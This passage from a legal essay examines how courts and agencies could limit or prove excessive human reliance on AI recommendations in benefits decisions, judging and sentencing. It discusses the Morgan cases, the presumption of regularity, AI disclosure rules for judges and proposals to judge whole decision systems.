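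| Ignoring relevant considerations (UK) | Looks lawful from the reasons | Unlawful if the mistake left out something important |
| Duty to consider personally (*Tickner*, Australia) | Unlawful, if the claimant can prove it | Lawful on this ground |
| Mental process (*Pintarich*, Australia) | Possibly not a decision at all | A decision, which other doctrines might catch |
| Reasonableness (*Haghshenas*, Canada) | Probably lawful | Probably unlawful |

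Only the doctrines about an official's state of mind prohibit signing a decision without reading it, and they are the hardest to enforce. American judges generally will not question officials about how they reached a decision, a practice associated with *United States v. Morgan* (1941). Judges can enforce the other doctrines from documents, but those doctrines allow any amount of reliance on a computer if the reasons and the procedure are good enough.

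Even under the doctrines about state of mind, a court asks whether the official considered the case at all, not how much they relied on the computer. An official who reads the file, has a doubt and then defers to the program because it is usually right has considered the evidence and has not closed their mind. That official may still have relied on the program too much, but a court would have no doctrine for saying so.

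A claimant who wins in court may not change how the agency uses its computers. Engstrom notes that challenges to individual benefits decisions do little to fix faults in the system that produced those decisions. A court that sets aside a refusal usually sends the claim back to the agency, where another official may decide it using the same computer recommendation.

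## How could anyone prove that an official relied too much?

Suppose the benefits official refuses a disability claim without opening the file, in a country where the law clearly forbids this. The claimant gets a letter with sensible reasons. Only the official knows that nobody read the file, and courts are very reluctant to ask officials such questions. In the United States, that reluctance owes much to a long dispute over the fees for selling cattle.

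### The Secretary and the stockyards

In June 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, ordered firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards to lower their fees. The law required a "full hearing" first. The firms brought 50 lawsuits, alleging that Wallace had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from his staff. A lower court struck out those allegations.

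In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that firms challenging an order by Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace should have a chance to prove that he had not considered the evidence himself. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." Wallace's order stated that he had carefully considered the entire record, but Hughes wrote that courts could not treat such a statement as conclusive, because officials could then set the law's conditions "at naught by mere assertion". Assistants could sift the evidence for Wallace, but the order was invalid if only an assistant had considered the evidence and arguments. An official who signed a computer's draft without reading it would fail that test.

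Wallace then had to explain how he had worked. The record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics. He had read parts of it to get the general sense, taken the firms' written arguments home to read, and discussed 180 proposed findings with the officials who drafted them. He changed a few rates and signed the order. When a lawyer asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, he said it represented "my own independent reactions to the findings" of his staff. An official today who skimmed a file and lightly edited an AI draft could truthfully say much the same.

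In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938), Chief Justice Hughes assumed that Agriculture Secretary Wallace had understood the evidence well enough. He wrote that it was not a court's function "to probe the mental processes of the Secretary" if the Secretary had given the hearing that the law required. The Court instead struck down Wallace's order because the officials who drafted the findings had also argued the government's side, and the firms had no chance to answer the findings before Wallace adopted them. But Wallace's testimony evidently mattered, because when the Court refused to rehear the case a month later, it cited his "frank disclosure" that he had not made the necessary findings from his own consideration of the evidence.

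Wallace issued a new order in 1939, and the firms' lawyers questioned him again. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), where Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that Wallace "should never have been subjected to this examination". He thought that questioning a judge in that way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility" and that officials who decide cases deserved the same respect. The duty announced in 1936 survived, but people who suspected a breach had lost the most direct way to prove it.

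### An old presumption with a higher burden

Cuéllar wrote in 2016 that the presumption of regularity emerged after *Morgan*. *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity* (Gavoor and Platt, 2022) traces it much further back. In 1789 an English court let prosecutors rely on a dead man's reputation as the parish constable, without proof that he had been properly elected. Early American courts mostly used the presumption to fill small gaps of this kind, and a challenger could overcome it with ordinary evidence. In 1926, in a case about confiscated German property, the Supreme Court required "clear evidence" instead. Gavoor and Platt argue that the precedents the Court cited do not seem to justify the change.

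The *Morgan* rulings made the existing presumption much harder to overcome when the question is what an official was thinking. The challenger needs clear evidence but usually cannot question the official, who is the person most likely to have it.

Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, explains that the Supreme Court narrowed the presumption in *Overton Park* (1971). A court may question officials if their agency has no proper record of why it decided as it did. If there is a proper record, the challenger must first make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". According to Kranz, that showing might come from public statements that contradict the official explanation, protests by career staff, or an unusually fast decision. The court can then order the agency to hand over documents and let lawyers question its officials.

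Whether an official's speed is "unusual" depends on how fast the rest of the office works. If one official approves 500 recommendations in an afternoon while the others approve 20, a court may see reason to look further. But if everyone in the office approves 500, the speed of the official who handled this claim won't look irregular.

Gavoor and Platt would require challengers to prove only that an irregularity was more likely than not. They would also generally reserve the presumption for high-ranking officials, which would exclude most people who decide benefits claims. Other scholars cited by Kranz think ordinary staff deserve it more, because they carry on the agency's work whichever party is in power. Kranz finds that the case law supports this view, since courts have tended to lose trust when senior officials prejudged a matter or overrode their experts. Judges may therefore be slow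 to suspect a junior official who follows the office's normal procedure, even if that procedure is to sign what the computer recommends.

Federal judges have recently become less trusting of the government. By March 2026, the online law journal Just Security had counted 90 cases in which courts expressed distrust of the government's factual statements, according to its *What the Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* (2026). *Trump v. Cook* concerned the president's attempt to remove a governor of the US central bank over alleged mortgage fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) dates the 5–4 decision to 29 June. The majority wrote that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption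 of Regularity”* reads this as permission to examine even a president's motives, though it acknowledges a narrower reading.

Most of these cases are about pretext, so they are little help against an official who relied on an AI draft and sincerely believed it.

### Cuéllar's proposals and their costs

Cuéllar made two proposals in The Regulatory Review that would make such reliance easier to challenge. He suggested "recalibrating" the presumption of regularity to ensure that officials have clearly recognised the risks of using techniques too complex or opaque for them to understand fully. He also wanted courts and lawmakers to take more seriously the idea of holding specific decision-makers accountable. In an earlier essay there, he had warned that automation could spread responsibility between an agency's leaders and the people or machines that designed its software.

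An agency could meet a requirement to recognise the risks by running an annual training course and collecting a signed form. A stricter version would put the burden of proof on the agency. Once a claimant showed that a program had recommended the result, the agency would have to produce evidence that an official had considered the case. That seems fairer, because the agency controls the software and can decide what it records.

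He also proposed that courts check whether an agency's stated reasons match the methods it actually used. One of his examples was a program to freeze the assets of suspicious organisations. The agency might justify the program by a threshold of suspicion set in law, while its algorithm kept redefining that threshold as new data arrived. Similarly, an official might tell a claimant by letter that their medical evidence was weak, when the software had based its score mainly on missed appointments. A court could discover the mismatch by examining the software, without asking what the official was thinking.

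But if the program did weigh the medical evidence, the reasons would match the method even though the official had read nothing. Comparing the reasons with the method is also harder with a language model, because its account of how it reached an answer may be wrong.

Cuéllar conceded that recalibrating the presumption would raise difficult questions about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence and answer questions. If an official spends four minutes on each claim, testifying for half a day about one refusal would take as long as deciding 60 claims. The official also probably wouldn't remember the refused claim.

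Examining officials would also make them less candid, a problem Cuéllar did not discuss. At the 1939 trial in the stockyard case, the firms' lawyers emphasised a memo in which one of Wallace's officials had urged points in the firms' favour. Staff who expect lawyers to use such memos against the agency may stop writing them. Officials might also avoid one of the better uses of AI, asking a program for the best argument against their own view, if a court could later read the exchange. Both problems are smaller if the court examines the program rather than the people, which is a good reason to start with Cuéllar's second proposal.

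### Judges and their oath

Litigants who suspect a judge of relying too much on AI can get even less evidence. *The right to a human judge*, a commentary on *FJL v TGO* by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, argues that South Africa's constitution guarantees a human judge but that the right is "difficult, if not impossible, to vindicate". South African courts keep judges' deliberations confidential, and no rule requires judges to reveal how they drafted a judgment or what their clerks contributed. Courts also presume that judges will honour their oath of office unless there is cogent evidence to the contrary. The best evidence would usually be in the drafts, which litigants cannot see.

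Judges need confidentiality so that they can try out an argument and abandon it, or tell a colleague that they are unsure, without the losing side using it against them. A judge who tests an idea on a chatbot and then rejects it has a similar claim to privacy. But confidentiality would also protect a judge who asked the chatbot who should win and copied the answer.

In *FJL v TGO*, Opperman made no finding that the acting judge had used AI, even though the father's lawyers had a confirmed list of false citations, which is much more evidence than most litigants will have.

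### What written reasons used to prove

Courts have been able to avoid questioning officials and judges partly because they can read the reasons given for a decision. Webber Wentzel quotes a South African Constitutional Court ruling that giving reasons is "a discipline which curbs arbitrary judicial decisions". Reasons were also evidence that the official or judge had done the work, because someone who had not read a file would have found it hard to write five detailed pages about it. Vague or standard wording was therefore a warning sign.

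A language model can now write those five pages in seconds, which makes detailed reasons weaker evidence that an official read the file. Suppose that 80 of 100 officials read their files and 20 do not. Without AI, 72 of the readers and two of the others write detailed reasons. A court that sees detailed reasons can then be 97 percent confident that the official read the file, because 72 of those 74 officials did. If all 100 officials use AI to produce detailed reasons, the court's confidence falls to 80 percent, which is what it would have been without seeing the reasons.

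The reasons can still reveal a mistake, but they no longer show that a person thought about the claim. The same problem arises under *Overton Park*, which protects officials from questioning when the agency has a good record of its reasons, because an agency can now produce such a record for every claim at very little cost.

AI can mislead the official or judge as well as the court. Webber Wentzel observes that a model's fabrications "present as law", which defeats a judge's ordinary means of review. An experienced judge will often notice when a junior clerk is struggling, because the writing becomes hesitant or confused, but a model can write about an imaginary case as confidently as a real one.

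### Asking judges to say so

The simplest remedy is to make judges and officials disclose their use of AI. Webber Wentzel found no binding instrument anywhere that requires judges to do so, and the guidance it describes is divided:

| Source | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Council of Europe guidelines, December 2025 | Parties "have the right to know" which parts of a judicial decision generative AI assisted |
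| South Africa's draft policy, according to press reports | Judges must disclose any material contribution of generative AI to a court document, and name the tool |
| England and Wales, October 2025 | Judges are "not generally obliged" to describe preparatory work, including work done with AI |
| New Zealand, December 2023 | Judges "do not need to disclose" their use of a chatbot |

The English and New Zealand approach treats AI like a clerk, so judges do not normally have to disclose its help. The comparison is less convincing because a program, unlike a clerk, can make the same mistakes for thousands of judges. A litigant who knows which program a judge used can at least look for its known faults.

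Webber Wentzel supports disclosure because a court could test the judge's own account of what happened in chambers instead of having to reconstruct it. If a judge declared that AI had only corrected the grammar, but the judgment cited a precedent that does not exist, the court would have a specific statement to investigate.

Disclosure shows only that someone used AI, not how much they relied on it. "I used AI to help draft this judgment" could describe a judge who rewrote every line or one who changed nothing. A cautious judge could put that sentence in every judgment, and readers would soon learn nothing from it. A less honest judge could stay silent, and Webber Wentzel notes that hidden use is likely to continue if it has no consequences. The word "material" in South Africa's reported draft would also let judges decide whether a contribution was large enough to mention.

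It would be more useful to require judges to keep their instructions to the program and the draft it produced, perhaps under seal, so that a court could examine them if a litigant showed good grounds for suspicion. Judges could evade this requirement too by using a private account, but they would have to break a clear rule to do so.

### What 1.2 seconds can prove

Software can record when an official opened a claim, which documents they looked at and when they approved the result. The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Cigna, a private American health insurer. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared each treatment with a list of the diagnoses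 Cigna would cover it for, and doctors signed the refusals in batches.

At that rate, 300,000 refusals took the doctors about 100 hours in total. Two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours. The average doesn't prove that every claim got 1.2 seconds, since a doctor who spent two minutes on one claim in 100 and no time on the other 99 would have the same average. But it does set a ceiling, because no more than one claim in 100 can have received two minutes. The general formula is:

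largest possible share of files read = average time per file ÷ time needed to read one

If the benefits officials average four minutes a claim and a file takes 30 minutes to read, they could have read at most 13 percent of the files in full. We can calculate this without knowing what anyone thought or which decisions were right. The method also works where override rates fail, because the time it takes to read a file doesn't depend on the program's accuracy.

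Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool rather than AI, that it checked the codes on common, inexpensive procedures, and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. If the only question was whether two codes matched, reading the patient's records might have added little. The timing is strong evidence that doctors did not examine most files individually, but it can't establish that the refusals were wrong or that anyone had a duty to examine the files.

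That duty is one of the issues in a lawsuit that patients filed in California in July 2023. They argue that their insurance plans promised a decision by a doctor. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling did not settle how the doctors had worked.

Time records can also protect people, as the fee records did for Reynolds in the South African arbitration.

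Once officials know that someone is timing how long they spend on a file, they can leave it open while they do something else. An agency could also record which pages they open and how far they scroll, but they can scroll without reading. If it measures how much of a draft they change, they can make trivial edits, such as replacing "however" with "but". An official who asks a chatbot on a personal phone leaves no trace in the agency's log. Closer monitoring also makes the job more unpleasant, and it can penalise an experienced official who reads quickly.

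Officials usually sign unread files to save time. If they have to keep each file open for 20 minutes to make it look as if they read it, they have less reason to leave it unread, unless they can use the time for other work.

### Testing whether anyone is looking

If officials record their own view before they see the software's recommendation, the agency also learns who then switched to the recommendation and in which cases, so it knows which decisions to ask about.

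An official can enter a guess as a first view, but an analyst has some chance of catching this. If the official flips a coin, the first views will match the program's recommendations only about half the time and will be no more accurate than chance. An official who gets the first view from another chatbot is harder to detect, because the entries would look accurate and independent.

An agency can plant errors to test more directly whether officials are checking. It inserts a few recommendations it knows are wrong, such as refusing a claim despite a decisive medical report, and stops any resulting decision before it reaches the claimant. Airport security services already do something similar by adding fake images of weapons to scans of real luggage.

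Unlike an override rate, planting errors distinguishes a careful official from one who signs everything even if the program is very accurate, because the one who signs everything will catch none of the planted errors. An agency would not need to plant many. If an official misses all 20 planted errors, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the official catches fewer than about 14 percent of errors of that kind.

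Planting errors might even improve officials' work, since people searching images miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But officials may learn to recognise the planted errors or warn one another about them. If most planted errors are wrong names or dates, officials will check those and overlook a subtle misreading of the medical evidence. Officials who catch many planted errors might also start to distrust a program that is usually right.

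The method suits benefits claims with clear rules much better than sentencing, where nobody could be certain that a planted prison term was wrong by six months. A court also could not safely slip fake precedents into a judge's research for a real case. It could give judges mock cases, but they would know they were being tested and would probably check more carefully than usual.

Claimants are unlikely to see logs or test results unless a court orders the agency to hand them over. An auditor such as the VA's inspector general does not have to overcome the presumption of regularity first, and can compare hundreds of officials at once. But an audit usually describes officials' habits rather than the decision a claimant is challenging.

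Timing comes closest to connecting the two. If officials had time to read at most 13 percent of the files, a claimant whose file was typical can argue that it probably went unread. That might be enough under the ordinary civil standard that Gavoor and Platt propose. A court that insists on clear evidence could reply that this file might have been one of the 13 percent.

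## Would it be better to judge the whole decision system than the human's reliance?

Time records and planted errors can show that an office probably leaves files unread, but they rarely prove what an official did with one claim. Some legal scholars think courts and lawmakers should worry less about the official and judge the whole decision system, including the program, the people who use it, their instructions and the appeals process.

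Suppose the officials in one benefits office sign every computer recommendation unread, and 8 percent of their decisions are wrong. The officials in a second office read every file and decide for themselves, and 12 percent of their decisions are wrong. If each office decides 100,000 claims a year, the second makes 4,000 more mistakes than the first. Yet a strict limit on reliance would require only the first office to change.

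### Which process makes fewer mistakes?

Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* that governments already run on algorithms, because human brains and official procedures also turn information into decisions step by step. These human algorithms are prone to tiredness, poor memory, prejudice and groupthink, and outsiders can't easily inspect them either. Coglianese and Lai would have agencies compare the two kinds of algorithm for each use. An agency would need evidence that a program improves on the current process, not that the program is perfect.

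Woods (2022), in *Robophobia*, argues that people make this comparison unfairly. They tolerate enormous risks from human drivers but may turn against self-driving cars after one fatal accident. They often prefer a human to a machine that performs better. Huq gives an example from Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective program for identifying defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to human judgment, which had a far lower hit rate.

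These arguments are strong because a limit on reliance protects the official's judgment even when that judgment is poor. The careful office gives 4,000 more people a wrong decision, and knowing that someone read their files may not console them.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that such comparisons make machines look better than they are. Programs work best with countable facts, but decisions about people also depend on facts that are hard to count. A program that leaves those out changes the decision itself. For example, a program that assesses disability claims can easily use a claimant's diagnosis and number of hospital visits, but it may have no place for the fact that the claimant can get dressed only because a neighbour comes in every morning. If the people who test the program also leave that fact out, the program will seem more accurate than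 it is.

An average also doesn't show who is affected by the mistakes. Nearly all of the careless office's 8,000 wrong decisions might concern people with rare illnesses, while the careful office's 12,000 are spread evenly. Both problems are reasons to measure results better rather than stop comparing them.

### Huq's well-calibrated machine

Huq examines the main reasons for a right to a human decision and finds that none justifies a general right. Machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. Human minds are about as hard to inspect as programs. A machine might even protect dignity better, because a claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger assess their failings in a hurried interview. Huq also doubts that an individual right would do much to curb the power these programs give to governments and large companies.

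Even defining the right is difficult, because every machine decision already contains some human judgment. People choose the program's goal and the data it learns from. Huq therefore interprets the right as a demand for human judgment after the program has assessed the person.

In its place, Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a program is well calibrated if its scores match what happens. Of all the claims it scores as 80 percent likely to be valid, about 80 percent should turn out to be valid. The scores in this example are perfectly calibrated for both kinds of claim:

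| Kind of claim | Program's score | Number of claims | Number that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back injury | 80% | 75 | 60 |
| Back injury | 20% | 25 | 5 |
| Mental illness | 80% | 25 | 20 |
| Mental illness | 20% | 75 | 15 |

Suppose officials approve every claim scored at 80 percent and refuse every claim scored at 20. They will refuse five of the 65 valid claims for back injuries, or 8 percent, and 15 of the 35 valid claims for mental illness, or 43 percent. A score means the same thing for everyone, but people with a valid claim for mental illness are more than five times as likely to be refused as people with a valid claim for a back injury. Except in special cases, no program can equalise all the common measures of fairness at once, so somebody has to decide which inequality matters most. Calibration doesn't guarantee useful scores either. A program that gave all 200 claims a score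 of 50 percent would also be perfectly calibrated, because half are valid.

Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do. At a minimum, the program must not rely on flawed data and must perform to the industry's usual standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves much of the detail to later work. A claimant could then challenge the program's data or its error rate, which an expert can examine, without proving what an official was thinking.

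Judging the whole system would not help everyone whom a good program gets wrong. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, who was refused federal housing assistance in Arkansas after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq responds that human review may help one person quickly in such cases, while improving the program would do more good over time. But someone who needs a home this month can't wait for a better program, and even an excellent one will make some mistakes.

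Huq's right also covers only part of what happens to a claimant. In the example, the wrongful refusal rates of 8 and 43 percent would probably fall if officials treated a score of 20 percent as a reason to look harder instead of a reason to refuse. The program's calibration would not change, but some of the 20 people with valid claims and low scores would get their money. A court that inspected only the program would miss this improvement.

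Huq considered the danger that officials would trust programs too much, but in 2020 found no strong evidence of it with machine learning. Huq suggested frequent audits as one safeguard. There is now some evidence from later experiments with caseworkers and doctors, which makes the audits more important. But to detect too much trust, an audit has to examine how officials use the scores.

### Making the agency prove its case

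Green agrees that human oversight is a poor safeguard but is much less trusting of government programs. After surveying 41 policies from around the world, Green concluded that requiring oversight can do harm as well as failing to do good, because it reassures the public that a flawed program is safe and gives the agency someone to blame.

Green's clearest example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit because of an incorrect match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief said that the technology had not failed and that "what failed was a horrible investigation". Yet by the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them the system.

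Agencies can also describe a program in two ways, depending on the audience. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get. When critics pointed to its limits, the service called it just a "second opinion" for staff to review.

Green would make an agency justify a program before using it. The agency would first have to show that the program does not violate basic rights, since greater accuracy can't cure some uses. It would then consider how far the decision depends on human discretion and how trustworthy the program is:

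| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy program | Mainly or only humans decide | Only humans decide |
| Trustworthy program | The program mainly or entirely decides | Mainly or only humans decide |

For decisions listed in the table as made mainly or only by humans, the program may play a part only if rigorous research shows that it helps. Developers would first test it with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would use it. If the results were good, the agency would publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how its staff use the program.

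Judging the whole system would prevent an agency from claiming to have fixed a bad program just by adding a human reviewer. Green argues that if a program needs many overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it. That puts the responsibility on the people who can change the program.

But the burden of proof falls more heavily on the new process than on the old one. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44 percent of food-stamp denials are incorrect. If an agency with that record has to prove that a computer program helps but never has to defend its existing decisions, it may keep a worse process for years. Green points out that an agency can reject a program and still reform itself in other ways. Coglianese and Lai's comparison seems fairer, because the agency would have to produce the same evidence about its staff as about the program.

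Public approval also has a weakness, because most voters don't claim disability benefits and might approve a program that saves money by refusing valid claims. Courts would still have to protect the people who are outvoted.

Green's plan still has the problem of measuring reliance. Its central requirement is a test of people working with the program, and the result depends on when they follow the program's advice and when they don't. But researchers would measure this across many users before the program affects anyone, whereas a court would have to try to reconstruct it for a single claim.

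### What is the human there to do?

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) accept that a human may be useful but object that lawmakers often add one without saying why. They warn that a badly designed combination can have the weaknesses of both human and machine. They argue that lawmakers should name the role the human should play, then design the job, the training and the program so that a real person can play it. The roles they describe include correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons, protecting people's dignity, accepting responsibility, slowing the process down and helping people to use the system.

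The benefits official could have any of these roles, and signing every recommendation unread would not defeat all of them:

| Role | What the official must do | Can an official who signs unread still do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | Notice when the program is wrong | No |
| Take over if the program fails | Keep the skill to decide alone | At first, but the skill will fade |
| Give reasons | Explain the result in terms the claimant can answer | Only by repeating the program's reasons |
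| Protect dignity | Listen to the claimant and respond | No |
| Accept responsibility | Answer for mistakes | Yes, though perhaps unfairly |
| Slow the process | Limit how many claims go through in a day | Yes, if each signature takes long enough |
| Help people use the system | Explain the forms and the appeal | Yes |

Lawmakers have had trouble with phrases such as "meaningful human involvement" partly because an amount of reliance that ruins one role may be harmless in another. An official who helps claimants with the forms doesn't need to disagree with the program at all, but one who is there to catch errors needs the file, enough time and some way of knowing where the program tends to go wrong.

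Naming a role also exposes bad reasons for having a human. If an official has no power to change the result and no time to read the file, the only role left may be to take the blame, which a legislature would find awkward to write into law. The Detroit officers took the blame for their department in this way.

The approach is less helpful when lawmakers want several things from the same person. An official who listens patiently to each claimant has less time to search files for errors, and one who must keep cases moving can't also slow them down. Lawmakers often agree on a vague phrase because they disagree about its purpose, so asking them to state the purpose may restart the argument. Even so, a clear role would give an auditor something definite to check. If the official is supposed to correct errors, for example, the auditor can plant some in the files and see whether the official corrects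 them.

### Reasons for a human that have nothing to do with accuracy

People may want a human to decide even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. They may want someone who can take responsibility, listen, exercise moral judgment and act with the public's consent.

Responsibility is probably the easiest of these to secure without a careful human in every case. When DOGE staff used ChatGPT to pick humanities grants to cancel, the judge held the government responsible for the chatbot's output even though nobody had meaningfully reviewed it. A legislature could likewise make every agency pay for its program's mistakes. But people mean more by responsibility than paying for mistakes. A defendant facing five years in prison may want to know that a particular person was willing to impose that sentence and defend it.

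Being heard matters to many people whether or not it changes the result. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people are more likely to obey the law after an official has listened to them, though Huq notes that other researchers have challenged this. Huq also says that some users of an automated therapist find it "easier to talk to" because they "don't feel judged". Some benefit claimants might feel the same. Since the argument is about what claimants value, a sensible agency could let them choose between a person and a machine.

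Moral judgment is harder to replace. A program could have an exception for a claimant who misses a deadline because her son has died, but another claimant will have a reason that nobody listed in advance. Huq replies that mercy can't be the basis of a right, because nobody is entitled to it. That is true of mercy itself, but a legal system could still entitle people to have someone consider their request. Huq accepts that machines should not make decisions with an ethical element, and much of what courts do has one.

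People who have to live under a government's decisions are entitled to a say in how it makes them, even if they choose a less accurate method. Green describes protesters with signs reading "Families over algorithms". Woods might see such protests as a bias that leads to deaths. Green's public review would give people a say without involving a human in every case. In Flint, respecting public opinion meant using a less accurate method, which left more defective pipes in the ground for a given amount of digging.

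These values don't depend on whether the official improves the result, but most of them require a stricter limit on reliance than the goal of reducing errors does. If officials are there only to reduce errors, a court can ignore how they work as long as the errors fall. But an official who signs a refusal without reading the claimant's letter has not listened to her or exercised moral judgment, even if the refusal was correct.

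### Cox on what "better" means

Supporters of human judges often say that a judge can explain a decision and a complex program can't. The program can print reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced its answer. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that a conscientious human judge may not give the real reasons either. (Hercules is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary perfect judge.)

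The argument starts from normative uncertainty, doubt about what one ought to do that would remain even if one knew all the facts. Cox invents a case in which an empty self-driving car is speeding towards a crowded junction. A bystander named Turner hacks into it and makes it swerve, which saves the crowd but injures a cyclist named Primo, who sues. Judge Mann is equally drawn to two theories of the law. Under one, Turner must pay because she used Primo's body as a means of saving other people, while under the other, saving the public is a complete defence. Under each theory, the opposite result is obviously wrong.

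Since Mann has no better reason to choose one side than the other, Cox says he can rationally flip a coin. But he shouldn't say so in his judgment. The case has a clear answer under both theories, so a ruling openly based on a coin toss would be wrong under either. Mann will therefore write an opinion that gives one theory's reasons and doesn't mention the coin toss. He has behaved rationally and in good faith, but his stated reasons don't fully explain his decision.

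The example assumes that neither theory puts much value on candour. If Mann also thought that judges owe the parties an honest account, he might do better to admit that he found the case hard. Cox accepts that judges sometimes do this and that it has drawbacks, but argues that the same gap appears when they resolve their doubts in less eccentric ways. Even if the gap appears only in hard cases, it still matters because those are the cases in which people most want explanations. The gap is also a problem for Cuéllar's proposal that courts check whether an agency's stated reasons match its actual method, because a conscientious judge could fail the same check.

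Cox is equally critical of scholars who ask only whether a human or a machine would decide better. Huq is the main target, along with Coglianese. Their argument assumes that someone knows what a better decision is, or that the designers can settle the matter by picking the most plausible theory and building it into the program. Cox uses a simple case to show what can go wrong:

| Ruling | If theory A is correct (at least 90% likely) | If theory B is correct (at most 10% likely) |
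|---|---|---|
| For the plaintiff | A minor mistake | Right |
| For the defendant | Right | A huge mistake |

A program built on theory A will rule for the defendant every time. Suppose a minor mistake does one unit of harm and a huge one does 50. At the probabilities in the table, the expected harm is 0.1 × 50 = 5 from ruling for the defendant and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from ruling for the plaintiff. So a sensible judge would rule for the plaintiff even if she thought theory A was probably correct.

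The program can reach the wrong result even when the stakes are equal. If theory A permits either ruling and theory B permits only a ruling for the plaintiff, the plaintiff should win, because that result is acceptable on both theories. A program that uses only theory A might rule for the defendant.

The calculation with 50 units of harm requires a common scale for the two theories' mistakes, and Cox acknowledges that rival theories often don't share one. Nobody has a general solution. But even without exact numbers, the example shows that following the likeliest theory in every case can be reckless.

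Cox concludes that the useful question is the "scope of choice", meaning how much to decide at once. A person can plan a week's meals in advance or choose each one on the day. An agency that adopts a conventional program settles thousands of decisions together, while a human can settle them one at a time. Settling them together is sometimes wiser. For example, drivers do well to decide in advance not to swerve for squirrels, because there is no time to think when one runs out. But the same rule works badly for kangaroos, which a program's designers may not have considered.

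Cox thinks a broad scope is probably right for self-driving cars, but that a narrower one may be better for courts, because part of a court's job is to work through hard cases. Cox offers no general method for choosing, so the argument is not a case for human judges everywhere. It also applies mainly to programs with a fixed objective, and computer scientists are working on systems that treat their goals as uncertain and ask people what they want. Cox suggests that judges might use language models to find conflicts among their own principles, but warns that a flattering chatbot could make them overconfident.

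### Benefit claims

High-volume benefit claims suit the system-wide approach well. Detailed regulations have already settled most value questions, so whoever decides has little discretion. Reviewers who can't see the original result can decide a sample of claims again and count the mistakes. With 1,000 claims from each of the two imaginary offices, a difference between error rates of 8 and 12 percent would be very unlikely to be chance.

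Judging the whole system is much easier than measuring one official's reliance, because reviewers can pool claims from everyone in the office and don't need to know what any official thought before seeing the recommendation. A legislature could set a maximum error rate, perhaps with separate limits for wrongful refusals and for each major type of illness. An agency that met those limits could organise its work as it liked.

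If the careless office's program does better alone than the careful officials do, paying people to sign its recommendations is a waste. Under Green's table, the agency could let the program decide routine claims and use its staff for appeals and unusual cases. That would be more honest than pretending to review every claim, and the staff would have time to read the files they were given. Claimants would need to know that no human had decided their claims, and the law would have to permit automated decisions.

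Most agencies will keep officials in the process, however, so a test of the system also partly tests how they rely on the program. In the earlier example, officials who followed the program on back injuries and trusted themselves on mental illness got 90 of 100 claims right, ten more than the program alone. Suppose the agency tests this arrangement and approves it at 90 percent. A year later the officials are busier and accept all of the program's decisions. The program hasn't changed, but the system's accuracy has fallen to 80 percent.

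Regular sampling would reveal the fall but not its cause. The officials may have stopped checking, the program may have got worse after an update, or a new kind of claim may have arrived. The agency would have to look at which recommendations the officials followed to know whether to retrain the staff or repair the program. In benefits work, an agency can use measures of reliance to diagnose problems, while the law limits errors.

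Claimants would still need to be able to appeal, because an error rate of 8 percent may be excellent for an office but does not help someone whose claim was wrongly decided. On appeal, a reviewer would decide whether the claimant qualifies, and would not need to know how the first official had worked. This works only if the reviewer does not rely on the same program, so a system with no limit on reliance at the first stage may need a strict limit at the second.

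### Sentencing

Coglianese and Lai's question about which process performs better cannot be fully answered for prison sentences, because nobody can calculate an error rate for them. An agency could compare the processes on consistency, cost or reoffending, but each of these covers only part of what a sentence is for.

Huq's proposal to let machines make predictions and leave moral judgments to people seems sensible, but the judge still has to combine the two. Even if a program's estimate of a 60 percent chance of rearrest is perfectly calibrated, someone must decide whether it should affect the sentence and by how many months. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* faced the same problem when it tried to limit the weight of a risk score.

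Green finds a contradiction in that ruling. A judge who may use the score only when the sentence would have been the same without it has no reason to look at it, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. Green thinks the court should have decided openly whether an algorithm may affect a sentence at all. For decisions that need a lot of discretion, Green would allow a program only after research showed that it improves human decisions. Researchers studying sentencing would first have to decide what counts as an improvement.

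Crootof, Kaminski and Price's approach works better for sentencing, because the judge's role is clearer than the right result. A judge is there to hear the defendant, weigh the purposes of punishment and take responsibility for the outcome. A court system could protect that role without knowing which sentence was correct, by giving judges time and withholding any recommended number of months until they had heard both sides.

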